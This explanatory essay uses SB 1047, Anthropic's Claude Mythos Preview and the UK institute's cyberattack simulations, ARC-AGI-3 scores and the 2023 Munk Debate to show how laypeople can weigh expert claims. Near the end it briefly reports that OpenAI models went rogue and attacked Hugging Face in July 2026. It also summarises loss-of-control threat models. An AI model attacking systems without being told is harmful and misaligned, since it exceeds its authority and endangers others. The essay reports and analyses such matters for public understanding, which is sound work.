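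## California's SB 1047 and conflicts of interest on both sides

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to take precautions against catastrophe. Well-known AI researchers campaigned for and against it, and each camp accused the other's experts of having money at stake. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to find out, so conflicts of interest ought to be among the most usable cues for judging experts.

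### The bill and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the bill's summary, reprinted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), developers had to write a safety plan before training such a model and be able to shut the model down completely. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) explains that a developer could be liable if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and its safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards. The bill also protected whistleblowers.

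Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun opposed it, so the Turing laureates split over it as they do over extinction risk. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Sharon Goldman, 2024) also lists Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group, and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li among the opponents. But someone who fears extinction can still think a particular law is bad. Ng did question the danger, asking in an interview with KQED whether start-ups should have to hire lawyers to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

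In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) objected mostly to the bill's design. She wrote that it would hold developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, discourage open-source software (which anyone can download and modify) and do nothing about bias or deepfakes. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine nine days later, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that companies would assess their own risks and that the $100 million threshold would spare small firms. A novice who assumed that every expert against the bill thinks AI is safe would be attributing to Li a view she didn't express.

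Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public false confidence. He then chose Li to help lead a group of experts on AI rules (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*).

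In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, also by Wiener. A California State Senate press release describes it as writing into law the safety commitments that the big developers had already made voluntarily. Before it passed, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

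### Two experts and their companies

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 and helped draft it. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which makes tools for testing and securing AI systems. In July 2024, the week Gray Swan launched publicly, Brandon Gorrell argued in the online magazine Pirate Wires that Hendrycks could profit from a market his own bill would create, since the version then before the legislature required outside audits.

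Hendrycks replied that the auditors would check companies' claims about what they had done, much as accountants do, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. Gorrell answered that companies would still need test results to show the auditors, and that Gray Swan's products could supply them. Nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on the bill and that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. He stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten values the shares he gave up at about $20 million, though that account is sympathetic to him and new companies are hard to value precisely. Hendrycks also advises Elon Musk's company xAI, and told Time that he takes a salary of $1 a year and no shares.

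An opinion piece in The Guardian accused Li of repeating misleading claims by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz without telling readers about her connection to it. Her article did not mention that she ran World Labs, an AI start-up. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* puts the start-up's initial funding at $230 million and names Andreessen Horowitz as one of the lead investors. The firm also led the campaign against the bill.

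The bill might never have applied to World Labs, because a company that has raised $230 million can't easily spend over $100 million on training one model. Li also wrote a good deal about universities, where she had worked for years. But readers couldn't weigh any of this if they didn't know about the company. Bengio's reply, by contrast, included a note that Wiener's office had helped arrange it.

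In both cases, an expert's beliefs about AI could explain the investment as well as the opinion. Someone who believes AI is dangerous is likely to support safety laws and to start a safety company, while someone who believes AI will mostly do good is likely to start an AI company and to oppose laws that might slow it down. So a match between an expert's financial interests and opinions doesn't show that the financial interests came first.

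A novice could learn more by comparing what Li wrote with what the bill required. She claimed that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source development because programmers would fear that models they had downloaded might be deleted. Bengio pointed out that developers had to be able to shut down only the models still under their control, an exception meant for open-source projects. Li also complained that no developer can foresee every use of a model. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill dealt with a short list of extreme harms and asked for reasonable safeguards against them. Marcus expects language models to disappoint, so he is hardly a typical member of the AI safety movement.

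Brookings (2024) found that some of the disagreement stemmed from potential misrepresentations of the bill's text. According to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, the start-up investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false". The claim had a distant basis in the July version of the bill, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. A developer who lied on the form might have faced prison, but one who merely failed to foresee a misuse would not.

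### Investors and philanthropists

Most of the money against the bill came from people who openly stood to lose by it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment. The firm and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies, but The American Prospect points out that both had invested in OpenAI, which also opposed the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, later said of his own part in the debate, "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation." According to Fortune (2024), he hoped academics and technologists would advise lawmakers in future.

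The American Prospect also examined three members of Congress from Silicon Valley who urged Newsom to veto the bill. Over their careers, the three had received more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and AI investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies in industry groups that opposed the bill. Both totals include donations by employees. A representative from Silicon Valley will receive technology money over a long career regardless of her position on one state bill, so a novice can't learn much from the donations without knowing whether colleagues who received less of this money were more likely to support the bill.

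The bill's supporters had funding too. Hendrycks's centre had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism (EA). Garry Tan of Y Combinator commented "EA just doing EA things" when somebody listed the bill's supporters with links to that movement, including groups funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

Philanthropic money biases research differently from an investor's money. Open Philanthropy would not have earned a return if SB 1047 had passed, so it had no obvious reason to want a false answer. But a donor who believes that AI threatens humanity will tend to fund researchers who agree, and those researchers know that their next grant may depend on the danger still looking serious. This can bias a field even if no one lies. Goldman worries about a similar case, in which a whole research community habitually overstates its evidence to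 outsiders to compete for funds. He thinks novices will find that bias much harder to detect than the bias of a single paid witness.

Belonging to a group can bias an expert as much as money can. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier called SB 1047 a "litmus test" for the AI safety community, whose members were unlikely to embrace anyone who opposed it. A young safety researcher who thought the bill was badly written had a reason to keep that to herself, and a financial disclosure would not have shown that reason.

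The accusations continued after the veto. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI alleged that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or for billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate them. OpenAI had its own interest in discrediting the advocates, since it would have to obey the laws they wanted.

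### When both experts have a stake

Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence of such a bias in the rival, and no other reason to prefer either, she is justified in trusting the rival more. He bases this on the common-sense idea that when two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person is less credible.

His evidence is the cancer-drug study, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits were unfavourable, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The reports were economic analyses, so they covered value for money and not only whether the drugs worked. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap came from slanted analysis, because companies might have paid mainly for studies of drugs they expected to do well, or left bad results unpublished. In any of these cases,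 a reader should be less impressed by a favourable report from a company than by one from a nonprofit.

The comparison was possible because some sponsors had no drug to sell. In the dispute over SB 1047, it is hard to find a group of experts who knew the subject well and had no investment, grant, employer or reputation at stake. When both sides have interests, the rule does not settle whom to believe. Goldman lets a novice favor the less compromised expert if the difference is clear, but he gives no way to measure that difference, and $10 million in grants to a nonprofit is not obviously more or less compromising than $230 million of investment in a start-up.

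Likelihood ratios show what such a measurement would have to do. Suppose two experts with equal conflicts of interest contradict each other, and each is 1.5 times as likely to make their claim if it is true as if it is false. Their testimony cancels out, because 1.5 / 1.5 = 1, and a novice has no reason to change her mind. If the first expert's conflict is milder and raises her ratio to 3, the combined testimony favours her claim by 3 / 1.5 = 2, which would raise a novice's confidence in it from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. It is hard to know, though, whether the first expert's ratio should be 3 or 1.5.

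At worst, a conflict of interest normally reduces the likelihood ratio of an expert's claim to 1, which means the claim isn't evidence for either side. A voter who learned about World Labs had a reason to give Li's opinion less weight, but no new reason to think that SB 1047 was a good bill.

### Claims that cost the speaker something

The few unfavourable reports from drug companies deserve extra attention because their sponsors would have preferred a different answer. Lawyers and historians similarly give extra weight to statements against interest, which are claims that make the speaker lose money, position or standing.

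Here is an example with invented numbers. A novice gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. An expert who would profit if people believed the claim then endorses it. The novice thinks the expert would do this 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27 per cent. Suppose instead that the expert would lose his job for endorsing the claim. The novice thinks the expert would then endorse it only 30 per cent of the time if it were true, because most people would keep quiet, and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, so the odds become 6 to 4, or 60 per cent.

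Silence, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the first expert, who had every reason to make the claim. If the first expert doesn't make it, the novice's confidence in the claim should fall from 20 to about 6 per cent. If the second expert says nothing, her confidence should fall only to about 16 per cent, since he would probably have kept quiet anyway.

Before SB 1047, AI companies could call for regulation with little consequence for themselves. In May 2023, Sam Altman urged Congress to regulate AI, which committed OpenAI to nothing. A year later, California was considering a bill with penalties, and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic did not support the bill at first, and Amodei said in June 2024 that such regulation was too early. After Wiener amended the bill to meet many of Anthropic's concerns, the company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". This is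 better evidence of support for regulation than Altman's speech because the law would have applied to Anthropic, although the amendments had presumably made it less burdensome.

Musk endorsed the bill too, even though he owned an AI company. His endorsement seems to go against his interest, and he had been warning about AI for at least a decade. But a law that slowed every large developer might have suited his company, which was trying to catch up. To judge whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest, a novice has to understand the speaker's business, which may be as hard to judge as the original question.

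Employees' motives are often easier to judge than owners'. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter in which current and former staff at leading AI companies supported action on AI risks, including the possible loss of control and human extinction. Those who still worked for companies that opposed the bill were taking some risk, though former employees risked less.

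The best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, who said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how it affected the company. He was 75 and already famous, so losing a salary can't have hurt him as much as it would hurt a 30-year-old researcher with a mortgage. Warning people about a technology he had spent his life developing may have hurt his pride more. He also gained a bigger audience.

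Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before its planned share offering. How much this cost him depends on how many shares he kept, since a former employee with shares still profits when the company does. Machine-learning researchers can also find other well-paid work. Employees who signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" risked less if their bosses privately agreed with it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed a slower pace two months later, but someone who signed in July may not have known whether their bosses agreed.

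None of these people was chosen in advance, and this weakens the evidence. Suppose that each of 1,000 employees has only a 1 per cent chance of resigning in protest if the danger is imaginary. The chance that at least one of them will do so is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996.

In a large industry, it is nearly certain that at least one person will resign whether or not the danger is real. A novice should pay more attention to how many people leave, and whether they leave safety teams more often than other departments.

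A statement against the speaker's interest is also much better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. The ratio of 6 was based on the assumption that an expert would rarely speak out if the claim were false. But an honest researcher who has wrongly convinced himself that AI will kill everyone has the same reason to resign as one who is right. If the novice allows for such mistakes by raising the chance of speaking out when the claim is false from 5 per cent to 20, the ratio falls to 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, and the claim takes her only to 27 per cent, no further than the self-serving one did. Coxon's resignation gives her good reason to believe that he is frightened. How strong it is as evidence about extinction depends on how often frightened AI researchers are right, and there is no track record from which to estimate that.

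### What disclosure does to advice

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to make experts declare it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 by asking people to guess the value of a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and received advice from someone who had examined it closely. The experimenters paid some advisers based on how accurate the guess was and others on how high it was, and told only some of the guessers how their adviser was paid.

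Advisers with an incentive to exaggerate did so, and they exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the incentive. These guessers made some allowance for the bias, but not enough, and they did worse than guessers whose advisers had the same incentive but hadn't disclosed it. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and that some exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

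Experts may not behave this way when their reputations are at stake, and a columnist can't tailor her advice to each reader. But the experiment is still evidence that one line about World Labs at the end of Li's article would not have been enough for readers to judge it accurately. They would have known to discount what she said, but would have had to guess by how much.

People can also discount evidence too heavily because of who funded it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs that varied in rigor and funding source. The doctors trusted trials less when told that industry had funded them, whether the trials were rigorous or sloppy. If doctors, who have some training in reading medical research, let funding count against good work, a voter who reads about Open Philanthropy's grants will probably let them count against a sound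 argument for regulating AI.

### Polls that gave opposite answers

Both sides also claimed that the public agreed with them. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), conducted for the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's centre, found 77 per cent support for the bill's main proposal. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), conducted for another co-sponsor, found 78 per cent among voters nationwide. But Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce used against the bill, found 28 per cent. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, got results in between in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and in a later poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

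| Poll | Month in 2024 | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | May | A favourable description | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | July | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt | August | Arguments against only | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action | September | A favourable description | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI, with a critic of the bill | September | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

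The favourable questions described safety tests that would stop AI from shutting down the power grid or helping to make biological weapons, and mentioned no drawbacks. Rosenblatt's question described "small startup companies" that might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", although the bill covered only models more expensive than any then known. The question just before it included the claim that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The American Prospect reports that the Chamber gave its result to a political newsletter before publishing the wording, so the newsletter's first readers had no way to judge it.

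The last poll in the table handled the conflict of interest better. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulation. Each could object to wording that favoured the other, so neither had to be neutral. A layperson who distrusts both men has some reason to trust a question they both accepted. The poll's result was close to that of the institute's earlier poll.

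In the same poll, support led by 62 to 25 per cent on the first question, and by 54 to 28 when respondents heard more arguments and said which side they agreed with. The lead was 48 to 33 when the pollsters named Hinton, Bengio and Musk among the supporters and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, academics and start-ups among the critics. The famous scientists clearly didn't win over large numbers of people. But the third question also included new arguments about innovation, and some respondents may have been reacting to Musk or Pelosi as political figures. Separating these effects would require asking similar people the same question with and without the names.

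We know more from surveys about whom people distrust than about whom they would believe. In David Binder Research's poll, 66 per cent of likely voters did not trust AI companies to pay enough attention to safety, and 25 per cent did. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* (2025), based on a survey of 1,400 Californians, concluded that lawmakers would win public permission for AI only if they showed their independence. A voter who distrusts OpenAI might believe a university professor, a nonprofit or nobody.

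Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do or bring about. The academics generally saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. This may be because they know more. But they have also built their careers on AI, and, as with the physicists at CERN, nearly everyone qualified to check their work has the same stake.

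## Claude Mythos Preview and a company's claim put to an outside test

When someone outside a company can check its claims, a layperson has less need to judge how much the company's interests bias them. The company that builds a new AI model is usually the first to make claims about what it can do, and it also decides who else may try it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous for general release, and a British government institute tested it.

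Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic claimed that only the most skilled people were better than the model at finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software, which automated tools had tested five million times.

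Anthropic expected that others would soon have models with the same abilities, and that some would be less careful. It therefore gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It also promised up to $100 million of free use. By October it was letting security professionals apply for access at three levels.

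Outsiders could examine the flaws that had already been fixed, but publishing descriptions of the others would have helped attackers. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash of the description, which is a short code calculated from its text. Once a flaw has been fixed and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and compare. A match shows that Anthropic had written the description by April and hasn't altered it since, but not that the flaw was serious or that an older model would have missed it.

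### A warning or an advertisement

Laypeople could take the announcement as a sincere warning from a company giving up sales to protect the public, or as an advertisement, since refusing to sell a product can make it sound powerful. Gary Marcus leaned towards the second view. "I feel that we were played," he wrote a day later, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the tests had been easier than real attacks and that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work.

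Anthropic lost something by keeping the model from most customers, so the decision was partly a statement against interest. But it also got a great deal of attention, and it planned to charge the participants once their free use ran out. The company could have been afraid of the model and still have welcomed the publicity.

OpenAI had met the same suspicion seven years earlier. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote coherent paragraphs, and said it would withhold the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who study language processing had reacted mostly negatively, claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only for publicity.

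OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages while outside researchers studied the risks. It started with a version 8 per cent of the full size, followed by versions about a quarter and half the full size. People surveyed by a team at Cornell rated the credibility of the full version's writing at 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version's at 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, which it did that November. Other researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

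On the day OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported a lack of misuse over the model's first nine months. That evidence came from the smaller versions and from copies that other people had made, so it doesn't show whether withholding the full model was unnecessary or had worked. The existence of the copies is a better argument against the delay than the lack of misuse. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Vanya Cohen, who had built one of the copies, as arguing that withholding the model did more to slow research into countermeasures than to prevent copying.

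Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told the magazine that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This reason for the staged release fits neither lay reading well. By his account, the release was partly a rehearsal, so OpenAI could have been sincere even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous.

### What the institute tested

The AI Security Institute is a UK government body that evaluates risks from advanced AI. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute had early access to Mythos Preview and could compare it fairly with older models because it had run the same tests since 2023. The institute gives a slightly different account, saying that it has tracked these abilities since 2023 but has kept building harder tests as models improved.

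The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

The second kind is a simulated attack on a whole computer network. One simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and ends with control of an imaginary company's network. The institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

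The institute cautioned that it had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and it did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

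Two writers drew different conclusions from the same results. Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that the institute's analysis supported Anthropic's claims, while Quinn wrote in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the question was still open. Willison was writing about the model's skill and Quinn about the threat to well-defended systems, so a novice who read only one of them would have missed half of the findings.

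In May the institute reported on a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute as saying that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts per version, luck could explain the difference. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones and finished nine of 20 attempts between them, the newer version would get at least six of those nine by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes luck less likely, but "twice as good" would still be too strong a conclusion.

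### Marcus and the trend

Marcus returned to the subject in May with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Mythos had reached about 16 hours on METR's graph of task lengths, and some people on social media had panicked. Marcus pointed out that the graph's measure was based on models succeeding only half the time and covered only software. He said Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines results from many tests.

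This is compatible with the institute's result, because the two measure different things. If an index is a plain average of ten subjects, a model that is seven months ahead of the trend in one subject and exactly on trend in the other nine will be less than one month ahead overall. The real index uses a more complicated calculation, but it can hide a large advance in one subject in the same way. Marcus granted that Mythos was "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors".

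Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index to try to settle the matter. The version of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The index includes the institute's tests, so a novice shouldn't count the two results as independent.

The index mostly measured skill at exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than older models at finding new ones. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Outside evidence therefore gives good support to Anthropic's claim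 about exploiting flaws but leaves its claim about finding new ones uncertain.

"On trend" also depends on which trend is used. *Claude Mythos #3*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, argues that earlier Claude models had scored poorly on the general index, so a Claude model that merely reached the trend had improved unusually fast. The institute has also revised its own trend estimate. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

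### What the test changes for a novice

Laypeople can't easily check a claim like "a leap in cyber skills". The institute gave several models a task whose success is easy to recognise and published how far each one got. Someone who has never heard of a network scan can see that completing 22 steps is better than completing 16, and that finishing three times in ten is better than never finishing.

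Anyone on the street could see Goldman's eclipse, but only a small group saw Mythos take over the simulated network. Novices therefore have to trust the institute about what happened in its tests, instead of trusting Anthropic about its own product. This is usually an improvement, because the institute isn't selling the model and would have had an interesting result to publish if Mythos had failed.

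Novices still have to trust the institute's competence, because they can't tell whether the simulated network resembles a real one or whether 20 hours is a fair estimate for a human. The choice of task matters just as much, since a network with active defenders might have produced ten failures. The institute plans to build such networks, partly because undefended ones will soon be so easy for the strongest models that the results won't show which is more capable.

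Access is harder to judge from outside. A company that lends its model to a tester can refuse to lend the next one, which gives the tester a reason to stay on good terms. The version the tester receives can also matter. According to Epoch AI, the version that completed Cooling Tower was the one Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April. So the institute's first report probably described a weaker model than the one already in use, though a reader in April couldn't have known that.

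The institute isn't fully independent either. It has no shares in Anthropic, but it exists to study AI risks and would matter less if those risks turned out to be small. It was open about the missing defenders, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to make Mythos look as frightening as possible.

Outside testers can also publish less than a reader needs. In November 2026 METR released a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the study as heavily redacted. Readers therefore had to take more of it on trust than they did with a count of completed steps.

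The same article shows that some abilities are hard to express as a count. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A novice can understand that result, but it depends on the staff's opinions about what is useful. Readers can also infer more from simple numbers than the tester intended. In January a researcher at METR (2026) complained that many people overstated the precision of its time measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

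### Two true scores for one model

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal, and scores better by using fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent on one set-up and 99.9 per cent on another.

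The set-ups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, unlike Astra's, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. Astra's score was almost 13 times Sol's in that comparison, but eight times Sol's when both used the standard harness. Both reported scores were accurate, but part of the difference between them came from the harness rather than the new model.

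The lower score isn't necessarily the more accurate one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the standard harness made its models look worse than they were. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Changing two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI uses those settings in its own products, so the higher score may be a better guide to what customers get, but the standard harness is better for comparing companies.

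A company can also run a test several ways and publish the best result. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on the OpenAI harness and got scores from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's launch page gave the highest score from any effort level and disclosed this in a disclaimer. Other figures on the page changed after publication. Astra's listed rate of making things up changed from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back within about a day.

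Even a result of 99.9 per cent doesn't settle whether Astra could match people at everything, which was the question many readers cared about. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

### From a passed test to a danger

Cyberattacks are one of the easier dangers to connect to a test, because a model that can take over a network can obviously do damage. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk requiring urgent action. That claim about danger also depends on who gets hold of such models and how quickly companies repair their software. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos on several cybersecurity tests, yet its release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied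 that these comparisons had used an early version of Mythos or tests that were nearly too easy for both models. It expected that wide access to Mythos would force companies to fix flaws much faster.

The institute's tests have much less to do with human extinction. They measured what Mythos could do when told to attack, whereas people who fear losing control of AI worry about what a system might do without being told. Some evidence about that came from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models went rogue and attacked the company Hugging Face. Forlini connects the incident with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The attack shows that such behaviour can happen, but not how often it would happen or how far it would go.

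A novice can learn more about danger from a test that AI systems fail than from one they pass. If a disaster requires an ability that AI systems lack, it can't happen yet, but once they have the ability, experts still dispute everything else about the danger. But the reassurance from a failed test may not last. In April a layperson could take some comfort that no model had completed Cooling Tower, but a model had completed it by the middle of May.

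## The 2023 Munk Debate and judging experts by their arguments

No outside test can yet show whether people will lose control of AI, so laypeople must rely mostly on the experts' arguments. On 22 June 2023, an audience in Toronto heard four scientists debate the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had called for a pause in AI research. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies AI and cognitive science. Bengio and LeCun had both won the Turing Award, so the audience couldn't use credentials to decide between them.

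Video Highlight's summary of the recording, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the main arguments. Tegmark gave three routes to disaster. People might give a superhuman AI goals that don't quite match their own, or somebody might use one to do harm. Companies, armies and governments might also hand over more and more decisions to AI, because any that refused would lose to rivals that used it. Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, so he saw no scientific reason why people couldn't build its equal, perhaps within a few years or decades.

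LeCun also expected very capable machines. He thought engineers would build them gradually, starting with something as clever as a mouse and checking that it was safe before going further, as they had with jet engines over decades. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too far off to count as a threat. She pointed out that similar predictions in the 1950s and 1960s had been wrong, and she worried that talk of extinction distracted from present harms such as disinformation.

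### What the votes show

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the resolution and 33 per cent against, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt's forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) gave the result as 61 to 39, and a commenter later reported a corrected count of 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the sceptics, although nearly two-thirds of those who voted still supported the resolution.

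Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) said this swing meant that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes can't show how many people changed their opinions, because they give only the net change. In a hypothetical audience of 1,000, the first vote would be 670 to 330 and the second 640 to 360. Thirty people might have changed sides, or 200 might have moved towards the sceptics while 170 moved the other way.

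It is even possible that nobody changed their mind. If 40 per cent of the sceptics answered the email and only 35 per cent of the others did, the same 1,000 people would send in about 132 votes against the resolution and 235 for it, or 36 per cent to 64. The organisers' page doesn't give the number of replies, so an outsider can't rule this out.

Even a perfect count would have measured persuasion, and the resolution was vague about what the audience was voting on. *Munk Debate on AI*, a 2025 forum post, quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" and LeCun as calling the risk negligible. A listener who put the risk at one in a thousand could have voted with either of them.

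### Judging the argument and judging the arguer

Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can give a novice reason to believe its conclusion. In the first, direct argumentative justification, the novice has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This is rare when experts disagree, because the novice lacks the knowledge to judge most of the premises, and the experts also dispute how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

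In indirect argumentative justification, a novice infers from how two experts argue that one knows more than the other, because that best explains their performance. The novice then infers that the more knowledgeable expert is more likely to be right. An expert shows what Goldman calls dialectical superiority when she offers a rebuttal to all her rival's evidence but the rival has no answer to hers. A listener can notice this pattern without knowing whether any of the rebuttals are true.

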